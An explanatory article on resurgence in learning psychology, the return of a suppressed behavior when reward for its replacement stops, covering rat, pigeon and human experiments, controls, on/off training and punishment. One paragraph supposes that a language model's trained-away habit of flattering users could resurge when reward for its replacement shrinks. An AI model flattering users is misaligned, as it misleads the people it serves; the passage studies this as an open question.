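# Resurgence: the return of an old behavior when reinforcement of its replacement stops

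## What resurgence is and how it is tested

In the psychology of learning, resurgence is the return of a previously rewarded behavior when the behavior that replaced it stops producing rewards. In the standard experiment, a hungry rat has two levers, and at first it presses lever A for food. Then lever A stops delivering food and lever B starts. Over the next sessions, the rat almost completely stops pressing A and presses B instead. Finally, B stops delivering food too, and the rat starts pressing A again, even though A still delivers no food.

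Researchers observed resurgence before it had that name. Epstein (1985), in *Extinction-Induced Resurgence*, found the clearest early examples in work that Clark Hull published in 1934. Hull trained rats to run down a 20-foot alley for food and then down a 40-foot alley. When he withheld the food in the longer alley, the rats tended to stop at the 20-foot mark. But Epstein noted that the report gave no measure of variability and that some of the rats had tended to stop halfway even while they were still getting food. Lay and Khoo (2021), in *Associative processes in addiction relapse models*, trace the later history through a 1951 conference talk and a rediscovery in 1970 to the 1980s, when Epstein and B. F. Skinner gave the effect its present name. Epstein meant the name to be purely descriptive. The principle of resurgence covers only when old behavior tends to return, whereas Freud's similar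 concept of "regression" includes a theory of why people fall back on old habits.

### Rewards, extinction and schedules

Behavioral psychologists call reward "reinforcement" and define it by its effect: a reinforcer is any consequence that makes the behavior before it more frequent. It can be the end of something unpleasant. *Six Reasons Why Applied Behavior Analysts Should Know About Resurgence* (St. Peter, 2015) describes an experiment by Bruzek, Thompson and Peters (2009) in which people looked after a baby doll while a recording of a crying infant played. The reinforcer for the right kind of care was the end of the crying.

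Extinction means withholding the reward that a behavior used to produce, and the word also covers the decline in the behavior that follows. Bouton, Maren and McNally (2020), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning*, conclude that extinction does not depend substantially on erasing what the animal first learned, although the decline looks like unlearning. Resurgence is one reason to think so. Extinction only withholds the reward, whereas punishment gives the behavior an unpleasant consequence, such as an electric shock for a rat or a loss of points for a person playing a computer game.

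Therapists who want to get rid of a behavior usually combine extinction with differential reinforcement of alternative behavior (DRA), rewarding a replacement while the unwanted behavior goes unrewarded. Podlesnik and Kelley (2015), in *Translational Research on the Relapse of Operant Behavior*, count DRA among the most common treatments for problem behavior, including self-injury and drug abuse. In functional communication training, a clinical form of DRA, a child who used to get attention by screaming learns to get it by asking.

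Few of the experiments reward every press. On a variable-interval (VI) schedule, a timer runs for an unpredictable interval with a set average, and the first press after the interval ends earns the reward. A VI 10-second schedule therefore delivers at most about six pellets a minute, or 360 an hour, however fast the rat presses. The rats that Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025) trained on this schedule in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* pressed about 47 times a minute, so the great majority of their presses earned nothing even while the lever was still producing food. A rat can therefore learn very little from one unrewarded press, and needs a run of them before it has any reason to treat the lever as no longer producing food.

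### The three phases

Shahan and colleagues used a procedure typical of current work. They tested 49 rats in five groups. Four groups received a variation meant to reduce resurgence, and the fifth, with ten rats, went through the ordinary sequence.

In Phase 1, the chamber held only the target lever, and pressing it produced food on the VI 10-second schedule for 25 daily half-hour sessions. Pressing this lever is the target behavior, the one whose later return the experiment measures. In Phase 2, the experimenters stopped giving food for the target behavior and inserted a second lever. Pressing the second lever, the alternative behavior, now produced food on the same schedule. After any press on the target lever, the alternative could not produce food for three seconds. Without this delay, a rat might learn to press the target and then the alternative as a single routine for getting food,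 which would keep it pressing the target. Phase 2 lasted 13 sessions, and by the end the rats rarely pressed the target. In Phase 3, which lasted seven sessions, neither lever produced food. The lights, levers and chamber stayed the same, so the only change was that food no longer followed the alternative behavior. Pressing on the target lever rose significantly from the last session of Phase 2 to the first session of Phase 3, and that rise is the resurgence.

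Researchers also run this design with pigeons, which peck lighted disks called keys. In one of Podlesnik and Kelley's own experiments, pecking a green key produced reinforcement in Phase 1, and pecking a red key did so instead in Phase 2. They compare each phase to a stage in a patient's treatment. Phase 1 represents ordinary life, in which a problem behavior gets results, Phase 2 represents DRA, and Phase 3 represents a breakdown of the treatment, in which nobody responds to the patient's new, acceptable behavior.

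St. Peter notes that "resurgence" can refer to the procedure, to its outcome or to the process behind the outcome. The difference matters when reading results, because an experimenter can run all three phases of the procedure correctly without getting the outcome, a return of the target behavior.

### From extinction to worsening conditions

For a long time, the usual definition of resurgence mentioned only one trigger. In the version that Podlesnik and Kelley took from Lieving and Lattal (2003), the old behavior re-emerges when the experimenter extinguishes the newer one. This definition did not fit clinical practice well. A therapist may begin by granting every request that a child makes, but no parent can keep that up all day, so the therapist thins the schedule, which means rewarding fewer and fewer requests without stopping altogether. St. Peter cites two studies that cut the rate of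 reward twelvefold between Phase 2 and Phase 3: a laboratory study by Lieving and Lattal and a treatment study by Volkert and colleagues (2009) with children with disabilities. Some of the old behavior came back in both studies.

Some definitions of resurgence now include triggers other than extinction of the alternative behavior. The clinical paper *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* lists extinction "or large decreases in the rate of reinforcement" as triggers. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, count any decrease in the rate or size of the reward. Other experimenters have brought the target behavior back by punishing the alternative or making it take more effort. Shahan and colleagues now describe the trigger as a "worsening of conditions" for the alternative, with extinction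 as one example. They also call the target "suppressed" rather than "extinguished", which includes targets that decreased for reasons other than extinction.

The wide definition is harder to apply. Whether an experimenter has stopped all reward is a matter of fact, but "worse" calls for a judgment about what matters to the animal: how often the food comes, how much of it there is, how hard the work is. The advantage of the wide definition is that it includes thinning, which clinicians do on purpose and can hardly avoid. It does not count every return of an old behavior as resurgence. The target must have earned reward in the past, something must have suppressed it, and the change that triggers its return must be in the conditions for the alternative.

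### Other ways an old behavior comes back

Several other events can revive an extinguished behavior, and someone who sees only the behavior return cannot tell which of them was responsible.

- Renewal follows a change of context, meaning the place or other surroundings. Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained rats to press a lever in one setting and extinguished the pressing in another; it recovered when the rats went back to the first.
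- Spontaneous recovery follows the passage of time. Gámez and Bernal-Gamboa, in an experiment that Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues summarize, had students shoot at enemy vehicles in a video game. The students fired more than 100 times a minute while shooting worked and fewer than 20 times once it had stopped working, and after a break of 48 hours they were back above 40.
- Reinstatement follows free rewards. A rat that has given up on its lever receives a few pellets without having to press for them, and begins to press again.
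- Reacquisition happens when the behavior starts to earn its reward again. The lever pays once more and the rat relearns it, typically faster than it learned the first time, as Lay and Khoo report for animals working for drugs.

In reacquisition, the old behavior returns because it is reinforced again, so only the speed of the relearning needs special explanation. In resurgence, renewal, spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, the behavior returns even though it still produces no reinforcement, which shows that some of the original learning outlasted extinction.

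In practice the causes overlap. When a treatment program ends, the patient may lose the reward for the alternative behavior, go home to a different setting, and not be checked for weeks. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues separated two of these causes, the loss of reward and the delay, with 80 university students who clicked on one of two on-screen keys to shoot down a plane. The students learned to use the first key in Phase 1, then switched to the second in Phase 2, when the first had stopped working. Half of them took the final test immediately and half took it two days later. Within each half, the second key kept working for some students and stopped working for the others. Averaged over the four test trials, clicking on the old key increased after either the delay or the loss of reward alone, increased most when students experienced both, and did not increase when they experienced neither.

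### Two controls

A rise in the target behavior during Phase 3 does not by itself prove resurgence. Animals and people often become restless and try different things when rewards stop, and some of what they try will be the old behavior by chance.

To check for this, experimenters add an inactive control response, an extra lever, key or button that is never rewarded in any phase. If the loss of reward stirs up activity in general, responding on the inactive option should increase along with responding on the target. If the increase depends on the history of reward, responding on the target should increase more. Epstein gave one pigeon three keys. He first rewarded pecks on the right key, then pecks on the center key, and never rewarded pecks on the left key. When he then withheld all food for an hour, the bird pecked the right key nearly 900 times and the left key 7 times, a difference too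 large for general restlessness to produce. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes a study in which Diaz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They trained rats on the middle one of seven levers and then rewarded them for pulling a chain instead. When pulling the chain was no longer rewarded, the rats' presses spread over the seven levers much as they had in the original training, with the most at the middle and fewer toward the ends.

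Lattal and Oliver (2020), in *The control response in assessing resurgence*, reviewed the experiments that included an inactive option and found that animals hardly ever used it, while people used it more often. Sweeney and Shahan (2015) titled their report of one human experiment *Resurgence of target responding does not exceed increases in inactive responding*. A human study that has no inactive option, or doesn't report responses on it, is therefore weak evidence of resurgence, however large the rise in target responding. Clinical studies have a further difficulty. St. Peter mentions clients whose aggression returned although nobody had rewarded it during the study. It may well have been rewarded earlier, at home or at school, and when a person's past is unrecorded, an experimenter can't be sure that any response has never been rewarded.

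The other control is a group that goes through extinction without an alternative. These animals learn to press the target lever, A, in Phase 1. In Phase 2 those presses are no longer rewarded, and there is no second source of reward, so the animals lose nothing when Phase 3 begins. If their pressing on A rises anyway, something else must be the cause, such as the time since the previous session. Only the amount by which the other animals' pressing exceeds theirs can count as an effect of losing the alternative's reward. The comparison is good but imperfect, because rats with a rewarded lever B may press A more or less during Phase 2 than rats without one, so the two groups can reach the test with somewhat different experience of extinction.

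The inactive response and the extinction-only group cannot replace each other as controls. A rat may ignore the inactive lever and still return to the target because a night has passed, which only a comparison with the extinction-only group would reveal.

### A return that usually passes

Resurgence takes time to appear and then usually fades. Epstein's bird kept pecking the center key for about 40 minutes after the food stopped, and it made all of its pecks on the old key in the last 20 minutes of the hour. In the study by Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues, students who lost their reward without a delay showed no significant rise in the old response on the first test trial, probably because they were still learning that the second key no longer worked. A test that is too short can therefore miss the effect.

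Resurgence fades because the target behavior is still not reinforced. The rat tries lever A, gets no food, and stops again, so Phase 3 acts as a second round of extinction. *The Need to Distinguish between “Lapse” and “Relapse”* (2025) argues for keeping the two terms apart, because researchers often write "relapse" when they have observed, under tightly controlled conditions, a temporary increase that continued treatment can remedy. But *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* points out that any increase in problem behavior can end in an injury to the patient or the caregiver. Outside the laboratory, the old behavior may also be reinforced again. If a worn-out parent gives in to the first new tantrum, the tantrums then continue because they are reinforced, which is called reacquisition.

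Developers train language models partly by rewarding some outputs over others. When a model has picked up an unwanted habit, such as flattering its users, they face a choice like the therapist's: they can penalize the habit or reward something else in its place. Resurgence is one way replacement can fail. The old habit may be suppressed rather than gone, and it may return when the reward for its replacement stops or shrinks, even though nobody has rewarded the habit again. Whether an AI system would show resurgence as rats do depends on how it learns, so lever-pressing experiments can't settle the question.

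## Animal experiments: how large the return is, what changes it and what prevents it

In an animal experiment, the experimenters know their subjects' whole history with the levers. The 49 rats that Shahan and colleagues tested in 2025 had never taken part in an experiment. At the end of Phase 1, the experimenters sorted them into groups that pressed the target lever at almost the same rate, before giving each group a different Phase 2. When the groups behaved differently in Phase 3, the difference in Phase 2 was the likely cause. Such experiments can establish what brings an old behavior back in rats or pigeons under controlled conditions, but not in other kinds of learner.

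### The founding experiments

Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath published one of the earliest demonstrations of resurgence in 1970. As Trask, Schepers and Bouton (2015) recount in *Context Change Explains Resurgence After the Extinction of Operant Behavior*, an old behavior declined faster when the animals could earn a reward in a new way than when extinction was the only treatment. But the old behavior returned once the new one no longer earned a reward, whereas it stayed low after extinction alone.

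In 1975, Leitenberg, Rawson and Mulick showed that resurgence occurs despite large changes in the procedure. It was about as strong when the alternative was reinforced on a fixed-ratio schedule, with a reward for every tenth response, as on a matched VI schedule. Resurgence also didn't differ between animals that pressed two levers and animals that pressed one lever and licked a spout, so the old behavior doesn't return merely because the animal confuses two similar levers.

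Epstein changed the order of events in 1983 by extinguishing the original behavior before he rewarded an alternative. The original behavior still returned when he stopped rewarding the alternative. His experiment with the three-key pigeon followed in 1985.

*Recency, repeatability, and reinforcer retrenchment* (Lieving and Lattal, 2003) reports four experiments with pigeons that first pecked a key for food and then pressed a treadle, a kind of pedal. In Phase 3 of one experiment, pressing the treadle no longer produced food, as in ordinary extinction, but food still arrived at unpredictable times whatever the pigeons did. Key pecking did not return, according to Lieving's *Repeatability, recency, and response recovery*, the thesis behind the paper.

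Winterbauer and Bouton (2010) similarly varied how rats received food in Phase 2. One group earned food with every tenth press of the alternative lever, another earned it at the same rate on a VI schedule, and a third received it at the same rate regardless of what it did. When the food stopped, all three groups showed high levels of resurgence, with no distinguishable difference between them. Other experimenters have obtained resurgence after rewarding animals every 20 seconds for leaving the target alone. An animal can therefore show resurgence without having performed any particular alternative behavior, but it needs a second source of reward that later stops.

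### Whether the alternative prevents learning

Leitenberg and colleagues proposed in 1970 that a rat busy with lever B seldom presses lever A, so it has few chances to learn that A no longer produces food. Under this explanation, the rat returns to A when B also stops producing food because, as far as it has learned, A might still work. Consistent with this, Rescorla (1993) reported evidence that animals learn extinction better when they respond more during it.

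But rats usually get plenty of chances to learn. Bouton and Schepers (2014) counted an average of 597 unrewarded target presses per rat in the first session of Phase 2 alone, in a group that later showed strong resurgence. Winterbauer and Bouton found more direct evidence against the explanation. With the alternative on a VI 30-second schedule, their rats gave up the target lever more slowly than rats that went through extinction without an alternative. They therefore made more unrewarded presses and should have learned extinction at least as well, yet in Phase 3 they pressed the target more than the extinction-only group. Epstein's 1983 result is also evidence against the explanation, since his animals went through extinction before they had any alternative to distract them.

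Trask and colleagues conclude that prevention is unlikely to be the main cause, but that it may contribute when the alternative behavior is reinforced so often that the animal has little time for anything else.

### What the original training contributes

The old behavior typically returns at a fraction of its former rate. In an experiment by Schepers and Bouton (2015), rats averaged fewer than ten target presses a minute in Phase 3, after reaching several times that rate in Phase 1. The rate in Phase 3 still depends on the rate in Phase 1. Winterbauer, Lucke and Bouton (2013) found more resurgence after schedules that had made rats press more, and after longer training.

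The form of the old behavior also returns. Cançado and Lattal (2011) reinforced the first response animals made after a fixed five seconds, a schedule that produces a pause followed by faster and faster responding. This pattern reappeared when the behavior resurged. Reed and Morgan (2006) taught rats three sequences of responses, one after another. When the third sequence stopped earning food, the rats' behavior most resembled the first sequence, not the second.

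Resurgence also occurs when the original reward is a drug instead of food. Quick and colleagues (2011) let rats press a lever for infusions of cocaine in Phase 1. In Phase 2, the lever delivered nothing, and the rats could earn food pellets by poking their noses into an opening. When the pellets stopped, the rats pressed the lever again, although it still delivered no cocaine.

Rewards that the target behavior did not produce can also strengthen its return. In an experiment that Podlesnik and Kelley review, Podlesnik and Shahan (2009) trained ten pigeons to peck a key that was sometimes one color and sometimes another. Pecking produced food about once every two minutes under both colors. Under one of them, the "rich" color, the pigeons also received free food about every 20 seconds, which gave them roughly seven times as much food as under the other color. The free food made them peck more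 slowly in Phase 1. But when pecking this key stopped producing food and pecking a second key produced it instead, pecking on the first key persisted longer under the rich color. When the second key also stopped producing food, pecking on the first key rose more under the rich color, relative to its original rate. In eight of the ten birds, the absolute rate was also higher under the rich color.

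The evidence on this variable is mixed. Podlesnik and Kelley themselves point to two studies that don't fit the pattern. Shahan and colleagues discuss an experiment by Craig and Shahan in which a richer Phase 1 led to *less* target responding in Phase 2 when the animals had no rewarded alternative, so a richer history of reinforcement does not always make a behavior more persistent.

### How often the alternative pays, and how much

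Researchers have given more attention to the rate of reward for the alternative in Phase 2, partly because a therapist can control it. The table shows results that Trask and colleagues collected from five sets of experiments. The middle column gives the maximum number of rewards an animal could earn per hour.

| Schedule for the alternative | Rewards per hour, at most | Resurgence when the reward stopped | Experimenters |
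|---|---|---|---|
| VI 10 s | 360 | Yes | Winterbauer and Bouton; Schepers and Bouton |
| VI 17.5 s | 206 | Yes, similar to VI 10 s | Schepers and Bouton |
| VI 30 s | 120 | Yes, similar to VI 10 s in one study | Winterbauer and Bouton; Bouton and Trask |
| VI 60 s | 60 | Yes | Bouton and Trask |
| VI 90 s | 40 | No | Bouton and Trask |
| VI 100 s | 36 | No | Sweeney and Shahan |
| VI 120 s | 30 | No | Bouton and Trask |
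| VI 240 s | 15 | No | Leitenberg and colleagues |

Bouton and Trask (2016) tested four of these schedules in one experiment and found that resurgence declined linearly as the average interval grew. The relation seems to flatten out at the rich end, since tripling the rate from VI 30 to VI 10 seconds made no clear difference. The schedule at which resurgence disappears varies between experiments. Podlesnik and Kelley's five pigeons returned to their old key after a VI 60-second schedule, but Sweeney and Shahan's pigeons did not after the same schedule. Winterbauer and Bouton suspected that animals could hardly distinguish the leanest schedule in the table from no reward at all.

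Rewarding the alternative sparingly leads to less resurgence, but it also suppresses the target less well in Phase 2. Suppose one rat's target pressing falls to 1 press a minute during Phase 2 and climbs to 9 in Phase 3, while another's falls only to 5 and also climbs to 9. The second rat shows half as much resurgence, but it was pressing the old lever five times as often by the end of treatment and is no better off afterwards. Shahan and colleagues interpret the literature in essentially this way, attributing the smaller rise after lean reward to the smaller drop before it. A smaller relapse is therefore not a good enough reason for a therapist treating self-injury to reward the alternative sparingly if the self-injury barely declines during treatment.

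The size of each reward involves the same trade-off. Craig, Browning and colleagues (2017), in *Resurgence and Alternative-Reinforcer Magnitude*, varied how much food the alternative earned each time. Larger rewards suppressed the target faster but led to more resurgence. In later work with mice, those that earned three pellets at a time for the alternative gave up the target sooner than those that earned one, and went back to it more when the food stopped.

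### How deep the cut is

Most experiments stop the alternative's reward completely in Phase 3. In *Resurgence and downshifts in alternative reinforcement rate*, Shahan, Browning and colleagues compared reductions of different sizes. Male and female rats earned food for the target on a VI 30-second schedule and then for the alternative on a VI 10-second schedule. In Phase 3, the alternative produced food up to 360, 180, 90 or 45 times an hour, or not at all.

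Target pressing grew exponentially with the size of the cut in reinforcement. Each further cut of the same size multiplied pressing by the same factor, so the last part of the reduction produced most of the increase. Males and females did not differ in any way that affected the result.

Lieving and Lattal cut their pigeons' food rate twelvefold, from VI 30 to VI 360 seconds, which left about ten deliveries an hour. Lieving reports that the old pecking returned less reliably after this cut than when the food stopped altogether, so even ten deliveries an hour seem to have suppressed some of the old behavior. He also found a correlation between pecking and the length of the interval, which suggests that long waits for food sent the birds back to the key.

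When Craig and colleagues made the alternative's reward much smaller without stopping it, the old behavior could return as strongly as when the reward was removed completely. Increasing the reward's size, however, does not generally bring the old behavior back. Resurgence therefore follows a worsening of the reward rather than any change in it, which supports the broad definition in terms of worsening conditions.

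### How long Phase 2 lasts

Winterbauer, Lucke and Bouton gave groups of rats 4, 12 or 36 Phase 2 sessions with a rewarded alternative and found no detectable difference in resurgence among the groups in Phase 3, even though a longer Phase 2 gives the animal more experience of the target going unrewarded. Lieving and Lattal likewise found that resurgence did not depend on how recently their pigeons had earned food by pecking the key.

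Shahan, Browning and Nall (2019), in *Resurgence as choice in context*, tested a range of treatment durations in rats and found a small effect. Shahan and his later co-authors consider it too small to matter in the clinic, and two clinical studies supported that view. Trask and colleagues suggest that duration may matter more when the alternative behavior is rarely reinforced. On the present evidence, prolonging a treatment with generous reward is a poor way to prevent the old behavior from returning.

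### Changing the rate during Phase 2

How the rewards are spread over Phase 2 matters more. Winterbauer and Bouton (2012) started rats on a VI 20-second schedule for the alternative and added 20 seconds in each of the next five sessions, ending at VI 120 seconds. These rats showed less resurgence than rats that stayed on VI 20 seconds throughout. It made little difference whether the rate fell gradually within each session or in one step in the middle. However, target pressing rose modestly during Phase 2 as the rate went down, while the alternative was still being reinforced, so part of the return had only happened earlier.

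In many drug treatments, patients earn vouchers only if they stay off the drug, whereas a rat in an ordinary resurgence experiment loses almost nothing by pressing the target lever. Bouton and Schepers made the two cases more alike. In one group, each press of the target lever meant that the rat could not earn food from the alternative for 45 seconds. This weakened resurgence without eliminating it, and the requirement to abstain might seem to be the reason.

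Bouton and Schepers also ran a "yoked" group, however. Each rat in that group could press the target without penalty, and could earn food whenever a partner in the first group had earned it. These rats showed the same reduction, so the requirement had worked only by changing the timing of the food. Under the requirement, rats that kept pressing the target in the early sessions earned very little, and earned a lot only once they had stopped.

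Schepers and Bouton tested the timing directly in 2015. Over eight sessions, one group of rats went from a rich VI 10-second schedule to a very lean VI 1,200-second schedule, which makes food available about three times an hour. A second group went through the same schedules in the opposite order, and a third stayed on VI 10 seconds. Both changing orders reduced resurgence, and the order from rich to lean eliminated it. Those rats pressed the target slightly less in Phase 3 than at the end of Phase 2. The two changing groups had the same average rate of reward, so the average can't explain the difference between them. Experience of scarce food reduced resurgence most when it came just before the test.

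### On/off training

If experience with scarce reward helps reduce resurgence, experience with no reward might also help, without a long period on a lean schedule. In another experiment in the same paper, Schepers and Bouton alternated daily "on" and "off" sessions during Phase 2. The alternative response earned food on a VI 10-second schedule in "on" sessions and nothing in "off" sessions, while the target response never earned food. One comparison group earned food on the VI 10-second schedule every day. A second earned it on a constant VI 17.5-second schedule, which matched the alternating group's average rate.

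Both comparison groups returned to the target in Phase 3 and did not differ from each other. The alternating group showed little or no resurgence. The VI 17.5-second rats had the same average rate of reward as the alternating group, so the alternation must have reduced resurgence.

This procedure is on/off training, known in the research literature as contingency discrimination training. The usual explanation is that an ordinary Phase 2 teaches the rat only that pressing lever A is not reinforced while pressing lever B is. When reinforcement for B stops in Phase 3, the rat has no experience of what A does under that condition. Off sessions teach the rat that when B is not reinforced, A is not reinforced either. Shahan and colleagues note that three on/off cycles can reduce resurgence substantially and that further cycles add little.

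Trask, Keim and Bouton (2018), in *Factors That Encourage Generalization from Extinction to Test Reduce Resurgence*, tested alternation together with treatment length, giving rats either 5 or 25 sessions of Phase 2. Alternation also reduced the return of the target behavior in this study. The general idea, as given in the title, is that the old behavior returns less when conditions during its extinction carry over to the test.

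The off sessions are a problem in practice because they withhold reward from the behavior a therapist wants to build, such as asking politely for attention. All earlier experiments had made the off sessions as long as the on sessions. In a 2025 experiment, Shahan, Hiltz, Avellaneda and Greer therefore tested how much they could shorten the off sessions.

In Phase 2, all 13 sessions for one group were 30-minute "on" sessions. The other four groups alternated seven 30-minute "on" sessions with six "off" sessions, whose length differed between groups. In one of these four groups, the first "off" session lasted 5 minutes and each later one was 5 minutes longer than the one before.

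| Length of each off session | Total off time in Phase 2 | Target pressing in the first session of Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 min | Clear rise |
| 5 min | 30 min | Clear rise, not significantly smaller than without off sessions |
| 15 min | 90 min | Smaller but significant rise |
| 5 to 30 min, escalating | 105 min | No significant rise |
| 30 min | 180 min | No significant rise |

Resurgence fell exponentially as the off sessions got longer, so the first few minutes of off time reduced it more than the last few. Cutting the sessions from 30 to 15 minutes reduced the benefit only modestly. Rats given 5-minute off sessions pressed the target somewhat less than rats given none, but the difference could have been due to chance.

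Shahan and colleagues describe resurgence as eliminated in both the 30-minute and the escalating group. The evidence is stronger for the 30-minute group, which showed no sign of a rise. The escalating group had nine rats, so a real rise could have been too small to reach significance. It is also unclear whether the escalation itself had any effect, because the group's off sessions averaged 17.5 minutes and its result was close to what the curve for fixed lengths would predict. Escalation may still have a separate advantage, since it allows training to start with short interruptions.

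Off sessions reduced later relapse without increasing total target pressing in Phase 2. Most groups pressed the target lever more in off sessions than in on sessions, but their totals for the phase did not differ from each other or from that of rats whose alternative was reinforced every day. Rats with off sessions pressed the alternative less in total, mostly because they nearly stopped pressing it when it was not reinforced. They went straight back to it in the next on session. Shahan and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a child's polite request will sometimes go unanswered in ordinary life, and the child should be ready to ask again another time.

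The result on total pressing may depend on the schedules. In every earlier experiment of this kind with rats, target pressing increased in 30-minute off sessions. Here it increased in the first five minutes but not over the session as a whole. Shahan and colleagues suspect that this was due to their Phase 1 schedule, which rewarded target pressing about every 10 seconds, compared with about every 30 seconds in the earlier experiments. If they are right, off sessions could produce more target pressing after a different history of reward.

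The rats with short off sessions pressed the target more even within those first five minutes, so the shorter measuring time can't fully account for their higher rates. They seem to have learned less from each off session. This fits the finding that animals learn the difference between a light that signals food and one that signals no food better when the no-food light lasts longer. Shahan and colleagues built the same assumption into a choice model of resurgence, which then described most features of their data well.

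### Bringing part of Phase 2 into the test

On/off training makes Phase 2 more like the test. Experimenters have also changed the test to resemble Phase 2. Bouton and Trask used grain pellets and sucrose pellets. Their rats earned one kind for the target in Phase 1 and the other for the alternative in Phase 2. In Phase 3, neither lever produced pellets. One group received no food, a second received free pellets of the kind it had earned in Phase 2, and a third received free pellets of the kind it had earned in Phase 1. Both kinds were delivered at the Phase 2 rate.

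The rats that received the Phase 2 pellets did not return to the target. The other two groups did, to an equal degree. This refines the conclusion from Lieving and Lattal's experiment, in which free food had prevented resurgence. Food prevented it here only if it was the same food that had been present while the target went unreinforced.

Therapists can't realistically keep delivering a treatment's rewards forever, so Trask (2017), in *Cues Associated with Alternative Reinforcement can Attenuate Resurgence*, tested whether a signal could substitute for them. In her first experiment, a two-second tone accompanied each reward for the alternative in Phase 2. Playing the tone again in Phase 3, without food, reduced rats' pressing of the target and helped maintain their pressing of the alternative.

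Five further experiments tested when such a cue helps. The cue worked whether the rats' own presses produced it in Phase 3 or it occurred from time to time regardless of what they did. Its pairing with food in Phase 2 did matter, and earlier attempts in the same laboratory with cues unconnected to the food had failed. The cue did not seem to work as a reward, because rats that could produce it by pulling a chain did not pull the chain more. A cue also did not help if it had followed presses on the target lever in Phase 2 instead of accompanying rewards for the alternative.

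Trask also gave rats two cues, both paired with food for the alternative. One occurred in sessions that included extinction of the target, and the other in sessions that did not. Only the cue from the extinction sessions reduced resurgence, so the cue had to be present while the rats learned that the old lever no longer produced food, not just be paired with food for the alternative.

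## When the old behavior was punished or outbid instead of extinguished

Extinction requires withholding the reward, which people who want to get rid of a behavior often can't do. A family can't stop cocaine from having its effect on the user, and a therapist can't safely ignore a patient who hits. They can instead punish the behavior, as developers do with unwanted outputs of language models, or outbid it by offering a better reward for a different behavior.

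Punishment usually suppresses a behavior while the punishment continues. *Effects of Punishment on Behavior in Concurrent VI schedules*, a University of Utah doctoral dissertation, concludes that how long the suppression lasts depends partly on the rewards available. It also concludes that punishment works less well when the punished behavior and the alternative have separate reward schedules than when they share one. This makes sense, because an animal with separate schedules gives up food whenever it avoids the punished lever.

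Behavior suppressed by punishment can return in some of the same ways as extinguished behavior. Experimenters used foot shocks to stop rats from working for the opioid remifentanil. When they then turned off the shock, left the drug available and injected the rats with heroin or a sedative, the rats began working for remifentanil again. Pelloux and colleagues studied drug seeking that returned after punishment when rats went back to the setting where they were first trained. Punishment, like extinction, evidently leaves much of the original learning in place.

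### Students who lost points

Okouchi (2015), in *Resurgence of Two-Response Sequences Punished by Point-Loss Response Cost in Humans*, tested 24 undergraduates in Osaka on a touch screen with eight white squares. The target behavior was a sequence of two touches, such as upper left and then middle right. For each student, Okouchi chose a sequence that the student had hardly ever made in a first session without points.

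In Phase 1, half of the students earned 100 points, worth five yen, for the target sequence, eventually on a VI 10-second schedule. The other half skipped Phase 1, so the target sequence never earned them anything. In Phase 2, all students earned points for a different sequence on a rich VI 2-second schedule and none for the target. Half of the students in each condition also lost 100 points for every target sequence, which made four groups of six.

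Among students who had earned points with the target sequence, those who now lost points for it made it significantly less often in the first session of Phase 2 than those who didn't. By the last session the difference had disappeared, because only one of these 12 students still made the sequence, and only once. So the penalized and unpenalized groups started Phase 3 at nearly the same level.

In Phase 3, no sequence earned or lost points. All 11 students who had stopped making the target made it again in the first test session, but so did ten students whose target had never earned a point, presumably because they were trying out combinations. Students made the target at a significantly higher rate if it had once earned points, which is the evidence for resurgence. The earlier penalty made no significant difference to this rate in either of the first two test sessions, although with only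 six students per group, a moderate effect could have been missed.

*Resurgence Following Response Cost in a Human-Operant Procedure* (Kestner, Romano and colleagues, 2018) compared treatment with and without a penalty in the same people. Three students clicked on a black circle and a white circle that drifted around a screen, while the background alternated between blue and red every two minutes. In Phase 1, clicks on the black circle, the target, earned points on both backgrounds. In Phase 2, only clicks on the white circle earned points. Clicking the black circle had no effect on the blue background but lost the student one point on the red background. In Phase 3, clicks no longer earned or lost points. Each student went through the three phases twice.

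The students generally stopped clicking the target faster and more completely under red. The table gives their total target clicks over the two runs of Phase 3.

| Student | Blue background (no earlier penalty) | Red background (earlier penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 416 | 443 |
| B | 401 | 373 |
| C | 153 | 172 |

Two students returned to the target slightly more after the penalty and one slightly less. The points had no value outside the game, and the students received course credit however they played. The game also had no inactive control response, so some of the clicking may have been restlessness. The alternating backgrounds could have made the totals more similar, since a student who learned on the blue background that the black circle no longer earned points could apply that on the red one.

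Both experiments used a penalty about as large as the reward. In *A parametric manipulation and meta‐analysis of target‐response punishment on resurgence*, Martinez‐Perez, Ritchey and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger losses would have a more lasting effect. They recruited participants online and paid 100 points, exchangeable for money, for each rewarded target response in Phase 1. In Phase 2, each target response cost 1, 100, 320 or 1,000 points, depending on the group. The penalties systematically reduced target responding in Phase 2 but did not affect resurgence in Phase 3, even when the loss was ten times the original reward.

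### Why the evidence is mixed

The disagreement comes mainly from experiments with electric shock. Okouchi describes two that used rats. In the first, by Rawson and Leitenberg (1973), pressing the target lever in Phase 2 produced a half-second shock instead of food, while pressing another lever produced food. When both the shocks and the food stopped, these rats pressed the target lever about as much as rats that had never received shocks.

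Kestner, Redner, Watkins and Poling (2015) got a different result. They also shocked some rats for pressing the target lever, but their rats earned food in Phase 2 by poking their noses into an opening. In the test, only one of the five shocked rats pressed the target lever more than it had at the end of Phase 2, compared with four of the five rats that weren't shocked.

Kestner's group listed five differences that might explain the conflict. Okouchi considers three of them unlikely: the reward schedules in Phase 2, the schedules in Phase 3 and the length of the test. The students he tested had simple schedules like those of Kestner's rats and an even shorter test, and their old behavior still returned. The other two differences are the strength of the punishment and the similarity of the two behaviors. Rawson and Leitenberg's rats switched between two levers, while Kestner's switched from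 pressing to poking. But Doughty, da Silva and Lattal (2007) found more resurgence in pigeons when the two behaviors were different, so the switch to poking is a doubtful explanation.

Shock strength is the more plausible of the two explanations. Okouchi gives inconsistent figures for the shocks, but in either version Kestner's were more than twice as strong as Rawson and Leitenberg's. The argument is tentative because it relies on results from students who lost points to explain a difference between groups of rats that received shocks.

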